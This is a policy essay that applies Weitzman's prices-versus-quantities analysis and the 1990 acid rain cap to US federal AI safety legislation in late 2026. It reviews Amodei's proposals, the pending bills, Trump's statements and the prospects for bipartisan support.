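Suppose the cost of cutting a ton of pollution is equally likely to be $10 above or $10 below the forecast, so σ² is 100. If c is $1 and b is $4, Δ is 100 × (1 − 4) ÷ 2, or −$150. When the cost is $10 below the forecast, companies facing a fixed tax cut 10 tons more than planned, when 2 more would be best. The 8 unnecessary tons cost society a net $160. Under a fixed quantity, companies cut 2 tons too few, which costs society $10. If the values of b and c are swapped, the tax is better by about $9.

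For sulfur dioxide, the formula probably favors a tax over the cap that Congress chose. Most of the benefit came from preventing deaths, which fall roughly in proportion to emissions, so each ton cut brought about the same benefit and b was close to zero. For AI, b could be very large. If models become catastrophic only above a certain level of capability, the restraint that keeps them just below it is worth far more than any other. A firm limit is then safer, because a tax that turned out slightly too low would let companies exceed that level.

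Uncertainty about the benefits does not appear in the formula because, on average, it affects a tax and a quantity limit equally. Stavins showed in 1996 that this uncertainty does matter if costs and benefits rise together. The training runs that companies would least like to give up may also be the most dangerous, since both profit and danger come from greater capability. Under a fixed tax, companies would pay and go ahead with those runs, which is another argument for a quantity limit.

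Weitzman's argument supports a limit on capability, however, and the compute example shows how quickly a limit on computing operations stops limiting capability. Weitzman assumed that regulators could fix the quantity that causes the harm. If they can fix only a poor substitute for it, a quantity limit may lose its advantage.

The formula also leaves out irreversible harm. It describes a single decision, with smooth curves and mistakes small enough to average out. A regulator who sets a sulfur cap too high can tighten it later, and many lakes will recover, but no later decision can correct a mistake that causes an irreversible AI disaster. An average can also hide the difference between a certain loss of $1 million and a one-in-a-billion chance of losing everything.

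Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher addressed part of this problem in another 1974 paper. They showed that when an action is irreversible and people expect to learn more about its effects, waiting has a value that an ordinary comparison of expected costs and benefits omits. For AI, this is a reason to set the limit on a single training run below what the best current estimate suggests and raise it as safety tests improve. Waiting also has drawbacks, such as delayed medical and scientific advances, but a government can correct a limit that proves too strict.

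## Whether a market approach to AI risk could win both parties

A binding limit on AI training would need votes in Congress. Democrats won both houses in November 2026 and take control on January 3, 2027, but President Donald Trump can still veto their bills. A market design could help win over Republicans if they mainly object to the form of regulation, but the bills and statements of 2025 and 2026 suggest that most objections are not about its form.

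### Amodei's plan and the replies

On November 30, 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which proposes five elements for a federal law on "frontier" models, the most capable ones. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes them:

- Companies assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using one internally, and they disclose serious incidents.
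- Government agencies, or organizations they license, test the models. The government can block a release or a training run that poses an unacceptable risk.
- Outside evaluators work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
- A speed limit stops AI systems from improving themselves without human involvement, perhaps through a waiting period before a much stronger model may help build its successors.
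- The law moderates how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

These are mostly prescriptive rules, but Amodei relies on a kind of market for voluntary measures. When recruits join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which gives those companies a reason to copy it. He does not think this is enough, because a single company that ignores the practice can endanger the public.

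In *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, a post for the conservative magazine National Review, Terry (2026) described the reception outside Anthropic as chilly. *AI leaders beg* (Axios, December 2026) reported that David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry controls the rules that should restrain it. A large AI company can afford evaluators and waiting periods that a start-up can't, so it may gain from rules that burden both. Sacks had made the same accusation against Anthropic in October 2025, when the company was mainly backing disclosure laws, so he seems to object more to the company asking for rules than to their design.

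Some critics on the left also distrust Anthropic, though they want more regulation. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that the company was winning the race it proposed to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. He asks whether the industry should police itself at all.

A permit market would not remove this suspicion and could easily deepen it. If the government gave free permits to existing developers, as Congress did with power plants, newcomers would have to buy permits from the companies they wanted to compete with. An auction would treat everyone alike, but Republicans attacked auctioned carbon permits as a tax.

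### Doubt, cost and federal power

In September 2026 Trump called fears that AI could destroy humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*). By early November he was saying "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*). On November 19 he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*).

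Trump has thus raised three objections in three months. People who think the danger is a hoax have no reason to pay to reduce it, even if a market makes doing so cheap. People who oppose all robust regulation would also oppose a cap, because a cap is a legal limit.

Trading permits among American companies would do little to ease the worry about China, even though that worry is about cost, which trading normally lowers. If a cap on training is tight enough to matter, American companies train less in total, whichever of them holds the permits. Amodei's answer is to slow China down as well, through stricter export controls on chips, a ban on Chinese access to foreign data centers and better protection against the theft of models. These trade and security policies would work equally well alongside prescriptive rules.

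The parties have also fought over whether Congress should override, or preempt, state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 for an amendment by Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, that removed a ten-year freeze on state AI rules from a budget bill. The bill had tied the freeze to federal funding. Nearly every Republican senator voted to reject a deregulatory measure that the AI industry wanted, though the vote did not concern safety standards.

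In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act that revived preemption. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the 269-page bill would have required audits of the leading developers twice a year and frozen state laws on AI development for three years. House Democrats rejected it within hours. A safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

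A market design doesn't settle the dispute over whether federal law should override state AI rules either. The acid rain program left stricter state limits in force, and Congress could do the same with AI permits or override the states completely.

The remaining objections are to the form of the rules, and these are where a market has the most to offer. When Obernolte and Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, Franklin praised it for not regulating every developer in the same way, and Obernolte wanted "clear rules of the road". Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes requirements that vary with a developer's size, along with independent audits. Both men wanted narrow, predictable rules, which either a market or an ordinary regulation can provide.

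### The record by instrument

The table lists the main federal bills and state laws by the instrument they use.

| Instrument | Bill or law | Sponsors | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure and incident reports | Laws in California, New York and Illinois | Passed by Democratic legislatures | In law |
| Liability for harm | AI LEAD Act (2025) | Durbin (D), Hawley (R) | Not enacted |
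| Limits on liability | RISE Act (2025) | Lummis (R) | Not enacted |
| Voluntary private certification | California's SB 813 | McNerney (D) | In law, without the immunity first proposed |
| Private audits | FRONTIER Act, July version | Obernolte (R), Franklin (R), Trahan (D) and others | Not enacted |
| Private audits | FRONTIER Act, revised version | Trahan (D) | Proposed |
| Licensing | MONITOR Act | Schiff (D) | Proposed |
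| Mandatory testing by the government | Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (2025) | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | Not enacted |
| Testing by the government, plus liability | SAFE AI Act | Jacobs (D), Beyer (D), Maloy (R) | Discussion draft |

Republican sponsors of AI bills have not mainly backed market instruments such as liability and private certification. Josh Hawley of Missouri sponsored a liability bill, but also one that would keep a model off the market until its developer had complied with a federal testing program. Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming wanted to shield developers from some lawsuits if they disclosed enough about their models. Republicans have thus proposed opposite changes to liability, the instrument that comes closest to a price on harm.

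*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the three newest bills would all create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. MONITOR would require approval before any release, while FRONTIER would set no binding federal safety standards. Both rely on private verification organizations, yet, surprisingly, neither has a Republican sponsor. Only SAFE, which would put government evaluators inside the companies, has support from both parties.

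Celeste Maloy of Utah, the one Republican behind the bill, explained her support in a statement from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). She said the bill gives companies clear rules, has outsiders check their work and leaves room for Utah to set its own safeguards, but she did not mention competition or prices.

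One sponsor is weak evidence of what the rest of her party in Congress thinks, especially since sponsors volunteer. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported in September that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill within a week, so interest is somewhat broader than the table suggests. But Congress has enacted none of these federal bills, and they have no roll calls to analyze like those on the 1990 amendments.

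States have moved faster than the federal government by imposing lighter requirements. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds that California, New York and Illinois built their laws around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. All three have Democratic legislatures, so the passage of these laws doesn't show that disclosure rules would attract Republicans in Washington.

Compulsory insurance has even less of a record. Hashim and colleagues compare the three new bills and describe liability rules in SAFE, but no insurance requirement or tradable permits in any of them. SAFE comes closest to tradable permits because it would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing center, limit how fast a company's capabilities grow or the inputs it uses to develop models. A limit on computing power could become a cap, and Congress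 could later make shares of it tradable.

The White House has been less hostile to intervention than Trump's remarks suggest. Its task force on advanced AI, the Super Intelligence Force, gave frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. Hashim and colleagues write that MONITOR's licensing system would in effect formalize the administration's current approach. A Republican administration already supervises releases informally, while its president opposes robust regulation. The administration seems to accept control that it exercises itself and resist control that Congress would impose, which explains its behavior better than a principled preference for markets does.

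### Objections to private oversight

Private oversight is the market-like idea that has come closest to becoming federal law, and many of its critics are on the left. Adam Schiff, the California Democrat behind MONITOR, argues in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that Congress failed when it left technology companies to regulate themselves on social media. He still supports private monitors if they are truly independent and the law requires every company to have them.

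In October Politico obtained a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had shown to lawmakers. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them as long as payment did not depend on the results. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The bill would override some state laws.

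Safety advocates were furious about Anthropic's draft bill. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that it was weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it already was. If an evaluator found a serious danger that was not yet imminent, the government would lack the power to act. Anthropic said it would revise the bill, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. The plan Amodei published six weeks later would give the government a much broader power to block any model that posed an unacceptable risk.

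In comments on another proposed framework, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) raises the practical objection that, with only about five frontier developers, government testing might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. But it also warns that the quality of government testing depends on how good the agency's staff are. Under the proposed framework, a developer could release its model if CAISI missed a deadline.

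Another objection to liability shields is that they may leave injured people without compensation. California's Democratic legislature removed the shield from SB 813, and a federal bill that offered immunity to win Republican votes would probably lose Democratic support.

### What voters want

In their study of carbon prices, Van Boven and colleagues varied both the policy and the party proposing it. Nobody seems to have run a similar study on AI that describes one safety goal and randomly assigns people to read about pursuing it through liability, licensing, private audits or government tests. Without such a study, claims about which of these policies Republican voters prefer are mostly guesses.

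The available polls measure general concern about AI. Hashim and colleagues cite a poll for their publication, Transformer, in which voters wanted the next president to support an AI slowdown. Gage (2026) reports in *The AI Factions* that 56 percent of voters in an NBC exit poll called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. But Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, doubts that AI decided how people voted, except in some local races. Both can be right, because voters can care about AI and still vote for their usual party.

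The midterms gave Republicans little reason to think that supporting AI safety would protect them. Public First, a campaign network to which Anthropic gave $40 million, backed candidates in both parties. Gage reports that the Democrats it backed won and the Republicans mostly lost. A network that opposes strict rules, funded by venture capitalists and OpenAI's president, lost all three competitive general-election races it entered. Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats that night, so these results mostly reflect the national swing.

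### January 1989 and January 2027

In both years, a Republican president faced a Democratic Congress, and the Democrats' seat numbers are similar. In *What a Democratic Congress Means for Oversight in 2027* (2026), Morrison Foerster expected at least 54 Democratic senators and more than 250 representatives, while Hashim thought the totals could reach 56 and 261. The table counts every member as voting and every Democrat as supporting the bill.

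| | 1990 | 2027, from early projections |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic senators | 55 | 54 to 56 |
| Democratic representatives | About 260 | 250 to 261 |
| Republican senators needed to end a filibuster | 5 | 4 to 6 |
| Republican senators needed to override a veto | 12 | 11 to 13 |
| Republican representatives needed to override a veto | About 30 | 29 to 40 |

In April 1990, 39 Republican senators voted for the clean air bill. Four to six might be enough to pass an AI bill if Trump will sign it. If he won't, about a dozen Republicans in the Senate and 30 or so in the House would have to vote to override a veto by a president of their own party.

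Predictions about Trump differ. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the administration was so opposed to regulation that it would veto anything Congress passed. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thinks Republicans have seen the results of their inaction and may cooperate. Hashim argues that Trump hates losing, may replace the advisers who led him to defeat, and will hear fewer complaints from companies that expect a Democratic president after 2028.

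None of them can point to a commitment like Bush's 1988 promise to cut sulfur dioxide, which he could expect voters to judge him on in 1992. Trump has promised no AI law and can't run again. If he signed one, he would more likely do it to claim credit for the outcome than to keep his word. The party-cue experiments suggest that his claiming credit would matter a great deal, because Republicans who would reject a bill from Schiff could support the same text if Trump presented it as his own.

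Trust between Congress and the executive branch is also much lower than in 1990, when George Mitchell and Bush's aides spent 130 hours negotiating in private. In November 2026 the incoming chair of the House oversight committee responded to his party's victory by saying "Lawyer up". *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) quotes Hakeem Jeffries, the Democrats' choice for Speaker, accusing Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and his department of "corrupt abuse of power" in a matter involving the chipmaker Nvidia. All three of the new AI bills would place the regulator in that department, so Democrats would be giving an official they plan to investigate the power to approve or block models.

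The investigations could also weaken voluntary safety measures. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) advises companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments, because those commitments will have to be consistent with what the companies tell Congress and regulators.

### No ten million tons

By 1989 environmentalists had been asking for years for a 10-million-ton cut, which everyone could measure. AI policy has no comparable figure. Anthropic's draft put numbers on what counts as a disaster, but nobody can measure in advance whether a model will kill 50 people. SAFE would leave the government to set the standards later. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state and foreign rules, finds growing agreement on broad outlines but disagreement over definitions and scope, details that have often held up legislation.

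Regional interests are weaker for AI than they were for acid rain. No group of ten states depends on unsafe AI the way the Midwest and Appalachia depended on high-sulfur coal, so a deal would face less regional opposition. But fewer legislators would have a local reason to vote yes, because no state gains from safety rules the way Wyoming gained from selling cleaner coal.

Data centers are the closest thing to a local interest in AI risk. Gage counts 41 local ballot measures on them in ten states, 40 of which went against the industry, and sees left-wing and pro-Trump populists on the same side. These voters may care more about electricity bills and land than about runaway AI. But the 1990 coalition also combined people with different motives, and limits on data centers would slow the growth of computing power whatever the reason.

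Only about five companies build frontier models, so the losers from a market approach are easy to identify, but compensating them would be much harder to defend than compensating utilities. Congress could justify giving a Midwestern utility free allowances because its customers would otherwise face higher bills. Free permits for AI companies would look like a gift to some of the richest firms in the world. One of the groups Gage describes, the AI populists, blames the people who control AI rather than the technology, and aims to make taking the industry's money a political liability.

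The 1990 law threatened coal miners' jobs, so Robert Byrd demanded aid for them. Workers who fear AI, by contrast, may lose their jobs if Congress does nothing. Anthropic has proposed wage insurance and a larger safety net, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), but those measures would compensate people for the effects of AI rather than for the effects of regulation. They might bring unions into a coalition for an AI bill without winning over anyone who opposes safety rules.

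Polarization makes all of these problems worse, with one exception. Holland & Knight (2026) observes that many congressional Republicans are now more populist and less protective of big companies than their predecessors were. In 1989 a market design appealed to Republicans who trusted businesses to find their own methods. The Republicans most willing to regulate AI today, such as Hawley, distrust AI companies and could see letting them choose their own methods as the problem.

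### A strict goal in exchange for freedom of method

The most promising idea to borrow from 1990 is a strict limit in return for freedom to choose how to comply. For AI, Congress could forbid a company to release a model, or use it internally, unless tests showed that the model could neither escape human control nor help an amateur build a biological weapon. The company would decide how to meet that standard, whether by filtering the training data, retraining the model or restricting who can use it.

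This exchange fits some of what Republican sponsors have asked for. Obernolte wanted clear rules that did not undermine innovation, and Maloy wanted developers to show that they had "done their homework". A law that set goals would also stay useful longer than one that required particular techniques, since the techniques change every few months. In a June 2026 essay, Amodei compared the approach to the Federal Aviation Administration, which tests whether an aircraft is safe.

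But the freedom to choose a method is worth less to AI companies than it was to utilities. In 1989 utilities had good reason to fear an expensive scrubber mandate. AI companies already choose their own safety methods, and no leading bill threatens to impose one expensive technique on all of them. Lawmakers would therefore give up very little by promising not to impose one. The companies would also be accepting a goal they may not know how to reach.

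The exchange becomes more attractive if companies expect something worse. The prospect of direct rules helped cap-and-trade win eight Republican votes in California's legislature in 2017. AI companies now face different laws in different states, the possibility of strict liability and local bans on data centers. Hashim thinks large Democratic majorities make federal strict liability and a federal moratorium on data centers conceivable. Trump's veto makes those federal threats less credible, but he can't veto state laws.

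The second difficulty is deciding whether a company has met the goal. AI has no equivalent of a smokestack monitor, so evaluators have to judge from imperfect tests, and letting companies choose their methods gives those evaluators a great deal of power. Much of the disagreement among MONITOR, FRONTIER and SAFE is about who should evaluate companies. Democrats who distrust evaluators paid by a company may insist on public ones, while conservatives may not want federal officials deciding which models Americans can use.

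Congress could instead offer developers predictability. If they already need the administration's informal approval, they face decisions with no clear standard and no obvious right of appeal. A statute could name the dangers that justify blocking a model, set deadlines, require written reasons and let courts review the decisions. Amodei asks for a defined process that would prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls", and the sponsors of SAFE promise due process. Conservatives who dislike administrative discretion could support such a law without accepting every fear about AI, and Democrats would get a check on Lutnick's department.

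SAFE already combines much of this, with government-set standards, public evaluators and emergency powers to halt a dangerous model. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but the bill's main provisions would take effect only after 18 months. Until then, the strongest bill would depend mostly on the judgment of an official whom Democrats don't trust and Trump can replace.
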